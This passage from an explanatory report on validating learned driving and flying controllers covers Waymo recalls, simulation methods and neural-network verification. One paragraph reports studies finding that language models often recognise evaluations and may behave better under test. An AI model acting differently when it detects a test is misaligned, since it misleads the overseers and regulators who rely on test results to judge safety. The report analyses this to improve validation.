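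1. Train the controller on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the controller drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the correct action.
4. Add these examples to the training data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The controller then learns what to do after its own mistakes. If it always recovers within ten steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most 10εT, or 0.6 in the one-minute drive instead of 18. The total now grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. In tests on a kart-racing video game, a controller trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off the track, and training it on more of those laps did not help. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the controller stopped falling off.

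ChauffeurNet, a learned planner that Waymo researchers described in 2018, also could not learn to drive well by imitation alone, even from 30 million examples of expert driving. The researchers added artificial examples in which the car had drifted from its path and had to return, and penalised the planner in training for collisions and for leaving the road.

Corrective data reduce compounding errors but complicate validation. Step 2 requires an imperfect controller to drive, either in a simulator or with a safety driver aboard. The data also cover only the mistakes the controller made during collection, and each retrained version may make different ones. Testers therefore have to run each new version in closed loop instead of replaying the old version's drives.

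Human learners get corrective examples from the first lesson. They steer the car themselves, and when they drift towards the kerb, an instructor tells them what to do. Even so, experienced people can make one mistake worse with another. In 2009, the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 responded to a stall warning near Buffalo, New York, by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. The crash killed 50 people. US airlines must now train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, so that they practise situations that competent crews almost never get into.

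### One driver in thousands of cars

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A month earlier, five had driven past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in one day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect.

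Seven people might also misread the same confusing cones, but cars that share a controller are more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose 4,000 human drivers encounter a new type of sign, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it. On average, four will misread it, and the chance that more than 15 will is about 1 in 200,000. Now suppose 4,000 cars share one controller, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unable to read the sign. The average number of mistakes is still four, but either none of the cars will misread the sign or all 4,000 will.

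This is a common-cause failure. Giving each car a second copy of the controller as a backup would not prevent it, because both copies would make the same mistake.

Cars that share a fault can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that robotaxis did this during the San Francisco power cut. Clearing them could mean moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system, including its remote assistance, treats each car separately.

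Hand-designed automation can have common-cause failures too. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after the same flight-control function repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet worldwide. Engineers could trace the fault to design decisions about that function, whereas with a learned controller they may know only that all the cars make the same mistake.

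Human drivers share some weaknesses, such as poor night vision and a tendency to drive drunk on New Year's Eve, but they differ enough in skill and caution that a single misunderstanding seldom affects thousands of them at once. Licensing relies on these differences, since a court can remove a danger from the road by taking away one driver's licence. Taking away a robotaxi fleet's licence also removes the danger, but it takes thousands of cars off the road. On the other hand, a company can send a correction to its whole fleet within days, while safety campaigns take years to change how people drive.

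### Did Waymo fix the school-bus problem?

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo driverless cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features that keep a car from obstructing "priority vehicles", including buses. These features caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes decided that a car correctly waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car on.

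The new release may well have predicted other vehicles' behaviour better on average, but it caused the fault by changing the information an existing feature received. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes this risk of machine learning as "changing anything changes everything". Retraining can have the same effect inside a single network.

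The first known event was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo's engineers found the fault the same month. They installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district complained of five violations after Waymo gave an assurance on 5 November. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the rollout had only begun that day.

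On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin. Topka (2025) asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company had stopped operating while children travelled to and from school, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service.

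The violations continued, and Austin had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The rate may have fallen a little, from 19 in about 14 weeks of autumn term, or 1.4 a week, to five in the next four or five school weeks. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car in the January incident, where a remote agent wrongly answered "No", was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four human drivers passed the bus before the agent replied, and another followed the Waymo past it. Even if the November repair had worked perfectly, it might not have prevented this violation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating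 another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further violation in Austin on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the repair was adequate and why violations continued. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the new software. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

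NHTSA's statement shows that the violations continued, but not whether they became rarer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and about nine school months passed between the repair and the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period and the rate had stayed the same, about 80 percent of the incidents would have come after the repair. If only 60 percent came after it, the monthly rate fell by about two-thirds, and the rate per mile fell further because the fleet grew.

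If Waymo's reply is accurate, it is better evidence of improvement. The company received 12 citations in seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the school weeks between the end of March and the query, so zero is very unlikely to be luck. But a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and issue a ticket. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing cars, while the reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses. The later changes have probably helped, but the first repair clearly did not solve the problem.

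Waymo could have tested the repair with staged encounters before releasing it, but the tests would reveal a remaining fault only if they included the conditions that trigger it. Even then, by the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that violations occur in fewer than one in 1,000.

It is unclear whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at stopping for school buses. Koopman says the company claimed they were better than human drivers even before the repairs, but he roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. People in the US illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year, judging by surveys of bus drivers. A proper comparison would also require knowing how often people and Waymos encounter a stopped school bus, and neither figure is public.

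Koopman also argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and reports that only about 2 percent of drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its software drives many cars and meets far more school buses than any one person. But human drivers do have an advantage, because a fine usually makes them more careful around buses without making the rest of their driving worse.

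Waymo's software update for freeway construction zones also failed to prevent another incident. After the earlier construction-zone incidents, Waymo stopped driving on freeways and updated the software to recognise the zones better, slow down in them and give them higher priority. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three Waymos entered another active construction closure, on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

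California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The ban will last until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo said the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions, and that the company also restricted freeway driving elsewhere. Even if no Waymo entered a construction zone in the four months between late June and early November, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that such incidents happened less than about once every six weeks.

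### What general-purpose models add

A general-purpose model may respond differently if it faces the same situation again. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often carried out a step in one attempt at a cockpit emergency and left it out in another. One reason is that models usually choose each word partly at random. Answers can vary even with that randomness switched off, because a busy server keeps changing how it groups requests, which changes how it rounds numbers.

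Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that grouping did not affect the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. Developers can therefore remove this kind of variation. But a car never receives exactly the same camera image twice, so giving the same answer to the same input does not guarantee consistent driving.

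Small changes in how an instruction is written can also change a model's response. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and punctuation, and saw one model's accuracy vary by up to 76 percentage points. That model is now old, and its successors are generally less sensitive. Still, testing a model on one version of an instruction doesn't establish how it will respond to every paraphrase that a passenger or air traffic controller might use.

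People, too, vary from day to day and misunderstand each other. Duty limits and medical checks reduce the variation but don't eliminate it. Ambiguous radio messages contributed to the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Aviation authorities responded by standardizing radio phrases further, and pilots read important instructions back so that controllers can catch mistakes. The same precautions would help with a language model.

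A model that can tell when it is being tested is harder to validate, because it may behave better in tests than in real use. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models a mix of test transcripts and records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people. The same year, Anthropic reported that when its researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, the model sometimes behaved worse, which suggests that recognising a test had improved its behaviour. Neither experiment involved vehicles, so it's unclear how much this would affect driving or flying.

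If a model behaves better when it detects a test, running more tests of the same kind will still overstate its safety. It might handle 999 of every 1,000 emergencies in simulation but only 990 in service, and a larger simulated sample would only estimate the simulation rate more precisely. Volkswagen deliberately used conventional software to make its diesel cars detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

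Drivers know when they are being tested, and many drive more carefully then than they will a year later. Licensing authorities accept this because police, speed cameras and accident records also reveal how people drive without an examiner in the car. Airlines go further and routinely analyse data from normal flights. Similar monitoring could show whether a general-purpose model behaves in service as it did in tests, but only after people have begun to rely on it.

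## Can simulation stand in for real miles?

Simulation can replace many of the road miles needed to measure how a controller handles dangers engineers already know about, but not the miles needed to discover dangers they have missed. Waymo (2026) says that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, many times its road mileage, and that its newest simulator can produce a tornado or an elephant on request. But nobody seems to have published a study that predicted a fleet's crash rate in simulation and then checked the prediction on the road.

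### Replaying recorded drives

The cheapest method is to run new software on sensor recordings from old drives and compare its plans with what the driver did. The images are real, but the test is open-loop, meaning the software's plans don't affect what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the published scores of eight driving systems on a replay test and in a closed-loop simulator. The overall scores ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. The collision part of the replay score had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop results, and with eight systems that could easily be due to chance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that replay scores agreed even less well with closed-loop driving than earlier research had suggested.

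Developers can also close the loop by letting the software steer a simulated car through the recorded scene while other road users follow their recorded paths. This creates false crashes. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the recorded car behind will drive into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

Waymo has used this kind of simulation to estimate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that Waymo counted 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles in 2019, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) says that some of the simulated collisions might not have occurred, because other people might have reacted, and that some simulated near misses might have been real collisions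 if the other driver had been distracted.

### Putting the machine into human crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) used police records to reconstruct 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. The researchers worked out how each vehicle had moved before the impact, then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. In the 39 simulations where it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82 percent of the collisions and made another 10 percent less severe. The remaining 8 percent were unchanged, and in all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

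The perfect score in the first group is less impressive than it sounds. If a drunk driver ran a red light and killed someone, almost any sober driver in their place would have prevented the crash. The study also started from crashes that people had, so it could not include crashes that only a machine would cause. Scanlon and colleagues ran each case once, without varying the uncertain details of the reconstruction.

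Their later study compared the software with NIEON, Waymo's model of a constantly attentive driver. When Waymo's software took the place of the 39 drivers who had to respond, it faced an emergency in only 16 cases, not counting the cars hit from behind. In the other cases, it had apparently avoided trouble earlier, for example by slowing down in time. The researchers started NIEON at the same speed and position as the software in each emergency. The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions, two more than NIEON, and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for NIEON. Two collisions is a small difference, but the software also had the lower injury risk in all 16 cases. Waymo built the software, the simulation and the model driver, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

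*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo makes the same comparison in thousands of other situations. Most of them begin on a test track, where staff stage a safe encounter and record it with the car's sensors. Engineers then change the other vehicle's speed or position in simulation to make a collision likely. If a situation would be too dangerous or impractical to stage, they build it entirely in simulation. To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries in each group of situations. Waymo does not weight the situations by how often they occur, so the results can't be turned into a crash rate.

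### Searching for failures

Ordinary simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, so waiting for it to produce a crash wastes most of the computing. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to look for the most likely way a system can fail. Likelihood matters because a search can nearly always find some crash, such as one in which an oncoming driver swerves across the road at the last moment. The method, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, works as follows:

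1. Engineers assign a probability to each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft.
2. The algorithm chooses a sequence of disturbances and runs the simulation.
3. The sequence earns a large reward if the system fails, or a penalty that grows with the distance by which it missed failing. Each unlikely disturbance also lowers the score, by the logarithm of its probability.
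4. The algorithm uses the scores to choose more promising sequences, and repeats.

Suppose one crash requires three independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance, and another requires a single event with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The second crash is 1,000 times as likely, so it gets the higher score.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulator allowed for the pilot to react, so the pilot began the advised climb from below the other aircraft instead of above it.

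The algorithm steered every encounter towards failure, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. The simulated sensors had no errors, and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search couldn't find failures that begin with a bad radar reading or a pilot who ignores the advice.

A variant of the method runs an old and a new version of the software side by side and rewards cases where only the new one fails. This could suit robotaxis, whose software changes often. It might have found the fault in handling school buses that Waymo introduced in its August 2025 release, but only if the simulator included school buses that behaved realistically.

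### Making rare events common

Stress testing finds failures but doesn't measure how often they would happen. Importance sampling estimates that frequency by making dangerous events common in the simulator and then counting each resulting crash as a fraction of a crash.

Suppose a controller crashes once in a million miles. The random error in a count is about the square root of the count, so engineers need about 100 crashes to estimate the rate to within 10 percent. Ordinary simulation would take 100 million miles to produce them. (This is one standard error. Being 95 percent confident of coming that close would take nearly four times as many miles.)

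Now suppose that every crash begins when another driver cuts in sharply. This happens once in 100,000 miles, and the controller fails to avoid a collision one time in ten. Engineers change the simulator so that someone cuts in every ten miles. The controller then crashes once every 100 miles, and 10,000 miles are enough for 100 crashes. The correction for each crash is

weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the simulator

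or 1/10,000 in this case. The 100 crashes therefore count as 0.01 crashes in 10,000 miles, which is the correct rate of one in a million.

The method fails if the engineers make the wrong events common. Suppose cut-ins cause half of the crashes and loads falling off lorries cause the rest, but the engineers leave falling loads as rare as they are on real roads. In 10,000 simulated miles, there will be about 50 cut-in crashes and a 99.5 percent chance of no falling-load crash. The estimate will then be about one crash in two million miles, half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 14 percent. In the other 0.5 percent of tests, a falling-load crash counts in full and raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The average over many tests is correct, but nearly every individual test is badly wrong. If the simulator contains no falling loads, the average will also be too low.

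Long drives add another difficulty, because a drive's weight is the product of the weights of all the decisions the simulator altered. Suppose it alters 200 decisions, and each is equally likely to multiply the weight by 0.8 or 1.2. The average weight is still 1, but a few drives have weights so large that engineers need roughly 2,500 times as many drives for the same precision.

Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by altering traffic only when a crash could soon happen. They trained a neural network to decide when, and with what probability, a surrounding car should make a hostile move such as cutting in. The network learned only from these critical moments, which made up less than 1 percent of the simulated driving. The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about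 30 percent.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Learned hostile traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
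| Real car on an urban test track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the short highway, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The measured crash rate implies about 37 crashes in those tests. About 3 million tests in hostile traffic produced roughly 10,000 crashes, and after weighting, the two crash rates agreed. When the researchers tried another training method, crashes became more and more common in the simulator, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low.

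Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match the results of the team's own simulation of ordinary traffic. They built that simulation from recordings of human driving and varied mainly the road layout and the other vehicles, not the weather. A 100,000-fold speed-up therefore saves a lot of testing but doesn't make the simulated traffic more realistic.

Simulated crash rates can also be hard to interpret. In *TeraSim* (2025), the open-source driving software Autoware crashed about once every 240 simulated miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as the average human driver, even though it was given the exact position of everything around it. But the human figure is close to the US rate of reported crashes, which leaves out many minor ones. A fairer comparison would run a model of a human driver in the same simulated traffic.

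### Generated worlds

In a conventional simulator, engineers build each object and write rules for how it behaves. A world model instead learns from video to predict what the sensors would show after each action, so it can generate scenes that nobody has built or recorded. Waymo based its world model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and trained it further to produce laser scans as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

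The British company Wayve has developed similar models. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes one that generates matching views from several cameras on British, American and German roads. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that its successor, GAIA-3, is twice as large and trained on ten times as much data. GAIA-3 can generate dangerous variations of a scene for what-if tests and show the same scene from a different vehicle's cameras.

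World models make it easier to simulate dangers that a company's own cars have never encountered. But someone still has to choose the right dangers to simulate, and the simulated versions have to behave like the real ones. Waymo's February 2026 examples of generated scenes included a flooded cul-de-sac. Two months later, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo has not said whether it had tested the car's software on generated floods, or how closely those floods resembled real ones.

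World models also have few real crashes to learn from. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) lists more than 12 million training samples. About 78,000 of them were meant to teach physical cause and effect, and only 12,000 of those came from public sources such as videos of collisions. The model can generate a convincing video of a rear-end collision, but the braking distance in such a video can still be wrong.

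In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) warn against using the same world model to train and test a controller. If the model understates how easily cars skid in the rain, the controller will learn to drive too fast on wet roads and still pass its test. They conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging whether a world model is good enough for safety-critical use.

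### Checking the simulator against the road

One way to check a simulator is to see whether driving software reacts to its images as it does to real ones. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), replacing real images with simulated ones changed where the software planned for the car to be four seconds later by a median of only 15 centimetres. The software made the same stop-or-go decision on 99 percent of images. This agreement is close, but a 1 percent disagreement about stopping is still large when the aim is to measure crashes that happen once in a million miles.

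Researchers can also check whether simulated and real tests rank driving systems in the same order. They would need more than a handful of systems, because if they compared six and found a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and real results, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. Even a simulator that ranked every system correctly could understate all their crash rates tenfold. Wayve says that GAIA-3's results closely mirror real driving, but James's report gives no figures. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models.

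Waymo's 2021 reconstructions allow a rough comparison with later road results. In simulation, the software avoided 84 of 91 collisions, or 92 percent, and the only ones it could do nothing about were those in which its car was hit from behind. On the road through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and rear-end crashes made up almost half of their injury crashes. The simulation therefore identified the kind of crash that would remain most common. The similar percentages are weaker evidence for simulation, because it covered only fatal crashes in one city and Waymo has changed its software many times since.

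Simulation can also make real tests more informative. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes a method in which engineers measure the same events on the road and in simulation, then simulate many more and use the results to correct for chance in the smaller road sample. The method can reduce the variance of the road estimate to as little as 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the variance to 19 percent, and the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for detecting a 20 percent fall in deaths would shrink to about 2 billion. But this would require a correlation that high for deaths, so the simulator would have to reproduce which particular encounters are fatal. The road tests in *Sim2Val* measured things like how well the car stayed in its lane, which engineers can observe on every drive.

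No amount of simulation helps with a danger that the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulator that tests one car at a time could not have shown the queue of requests to remote agents that stranded Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. After 275 million real miles without a death, under the 3/n rule, dangers missing from the simulator could still kill someone as often as once every 92 million miles, and more simulated miles would not lower that limit. That is about the death rate from all causes when people drive.

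Waymo similarly said in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that neither simulation nor real driving alone could justify a confident decision to deploy. It also said that it used test tracks to check the assumptions in its simulations.

### What flight simulators can show about an automated pilot

Experienced airline pilots can qualify on a new type of aircraft entirely in a simulator, so their first flight in the real one may carry passengers, with a training captain in the other seat. Regulators allow this because the simulator has to match measurements from real test flights, such as how quickly the aircraft rolls or climbs.

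A simulator is less reliable outside the range of the measurements it is based on. Because test pilots rarely take airliners deep into a stall, many simulators represented stalls poorly. The FAA had to set new standards before airlines could use simulators for the full-stall training that followed the Colgan Air crash.

Poor simulation can also teach bad habits. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 flew into another aircraft's wake, and the first officer moved the rudder so violently that the tail fin broke off. The crash killed 265 people. Investigators found that the airline's training had contributed, and that one simulator exercise could have given him an exaggerated idea of what a wake does to an airliner. A controller trained by reinforcement learning would be at least as vulnerable to such errors, because it may have no experience outside the simulator to correct them.

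Flight simulators are most useful for testing an automated pilot on well-understood emergencies. Suppose an engine fails once every 100,000 flight hours, and the automated pilot lands safely after each of 3,000 varied simulated failures. By the 3/n rule, it would crash after fewer than about 1 in 1,000 engine failures, so engine failures would cause less than one crash every 100 million hours. For comparison, airlines have a fatal accident of any kind about once every 13 million hours. A few thousand simulated flights can provide evidence that would take many millions of real hours to collect, as long as real engine failures resemble the simulated ones.

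Testing a learned vision system in simulation is harder. Simulator graphics only have to be good enough for people, who can recognise a runway even in a crude drawing. A neural network may depend on textures that the graphics lack, or fail in a kind of glare that they don't reproduce.

Even a perfect score on a human pilot's simulator test would be weaker evidence of safety for an automated pilot than for a person, because regulators know only how safely people fly after passing it.

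## Can mathematical proof or a simple backup make a learned controller safe?

Proofs and backups work best against dangers that engineers can describe with a few numbers, such as distance, height and speed. Verification programs can determine within seconds whether a small collision-avoidance network ever gives a certain kind of bad advice, but nobody can prove that a vision network will always detect a child. A backup only has to detect that the vehicle is about to leave a safe region and then take over, which doesn't require knowing how the learned controller works. The US Air Force credits one such system with saving 12 pilots. The value of a backup depends largely on how often the controller's failures also disable the backup.

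### What a proof about a network states

A proof about a neural network shows that its output has a certain property for every input in a stated region, whereas a test checks one input at a time.

Many networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum and pass it on if it is positive, or pass on zero if it is not. While no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a straight-line formula. Take a toy controller that converts a danger score x, between −5 and 5, into brake pressure y:

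y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1, which is full braking. If both units are off, y is 0. If only the first is on, x is at most 1 and y equals x. If both are on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The second unit can't be on while the first is off, so these three cases cover every x and the claim is true.

A network of 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to avoid checking them all and applies it to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An earlier version of ACAS Xu used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks of 300 units each, totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance, direction and heading of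 the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

Reluplex tries to break the property:

1. Engineers specify a region of inputs and an output that would violate the property.
2. The program searches for an input in that region that gives that output. At first it lets some units have values that don't match their inputs.
3. It repairs these mismatches one by one. If a unit needs repairing too often, the program examines the "on" and "off" cases separately.
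4. If it removes every mismatch, it has found a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

Settling about a tenth of the units often determined all the others. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

One property concerns an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft travelling at more than 950 feet per second. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested would rate "no turn" as the best option in this situation. But the two aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at the same height they would meet in less than a second. The proof doesn't show that the networks would have advised a turn in time.

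Reluplex also found a case in which a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Another property failed on 35 networks because it had not allowed for their bias towards repeating their previous advice, and the researchers judged this behaviour acceptable. The usefulness of a proof therefore depends on which property engineers choose to prove. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, and left that for later work.

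### What the tools can verify now

In 2017, Reluplex took an average of nearly three hours per network to prove one of its properties, and ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of about two minutes per query, and that most queries took only seconds. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main competition. The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers had created in two months with the coding tool Claude Code.

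The table shows some of the winner's results.

| Network | What each query covers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ranges of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier with 138 million parameters | Changes to the pixels of a known photo | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | Changes to the pixels of a known image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
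| Traffic sign classifiers | Changes to the pixels of a known image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Safety checks for simple control tasks | Every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Controller for a simulated drone | Bands of states around a target | 68 | 12 | 0 |

The photo classifier has about 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as an ACAS Xu network. But the proofs about it cover only small variations on known photos, whereas some of the ACAS Xu proofs cover many miles of airspace.

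The tools can also be wrong. In an additional set of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, while two other tools each reported counterexamples to 17. So at least one property had both a proof and a reported counterexample. Rounding is a likely reason, because the organisers did not penalise counterexamples that missed by a tiny margin. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

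### Why proofs stop at the camera

Engineers can define "an aircraft 1,500 feet ahead" with numbers that the network receives directly, but they have no such definition of "a child" in pixel values. Instead, they take a photo labelled by a person and check whether the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes slightly.

Such a region contains an enormous number of images, but almost all of them look like the original photo with faint noise. If a child in a dark coat moves slightly to the left in front of a pale wall, some pixels may change by more than 100 out of 255 brightness steps. The new image is then far outside the region, and the proof doesn't apply to it. A tool can also prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the region even when that answer is wrong, such as when the network mistakes the child for a letterbox in every image.

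The proven regions can be very small. The queries for the indoor classifiers cover camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. Covering one metre of movement would take 50,000 of these proofs, for one object seen from one direction. A car at 50 km/h passes through one such region in less than two millionths of a second.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list classifiers for small photos of ten kinds of object. One network, trained to tolerate changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255, classified 84 percent of test images correctly and provably kept the right answer despite such changes for 66 percent. For a similar network trained to tolerate 8 steps, those figures were 57 and 35 percent, and neither network would be adequate for detecting pedestrians.

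A more ambitious approach is to connect the vision network to a second network that generates its images. In one benchmark, the combined network steers a taxiing aircraft, and its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Tools could prove properties for whole ranges of positions and settled all 60 queries. But this approach has the same weakness as simulation, because the proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway with glare, the proofs don't cover one.

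General-purpose models are even harder to verify. They commonly have billions of parameters, and their instructions are as hard to define mathematically as a child in a photo. One benchmark includes sentences that ask whether a chatbot is human. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a tiny network classifies it. The proofs cover the tiny network but not the language model.

### Proving that a vehicle stays safe

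To prove that a controller is safe over a whole trip, and not just for a single output, engineers also need a model of how the vehicle moves. They then try to find a region of safe states that the vehicle can't leave. If the controller's action from every state in the region keeps the vehicle inside it for the next step, a vehicle that starts inside will stay inside for as long as the model is accurate.

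The last two rows of the table are proofs of this general kind. The simple control tasks have two to six state variables, such as position and speed. The simulated drone has six and moves in only two dimensions. For the drone, the tool checks that a quantity similar to energy keeps falling, so that the drone settles at its target. The model of the drone's motion is a small neural network trained to approximate the real physics, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation error.

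A busy junction has many more variables, including what each person there will do next. A proof would have to assume limits on their behaviour, for example that nobody runs faster than 10 metres per second. The car can never move if these limits are too generous, but people will sometimes break limits that are too strict, and then the proof will not apply.

### How a simple backup takes over

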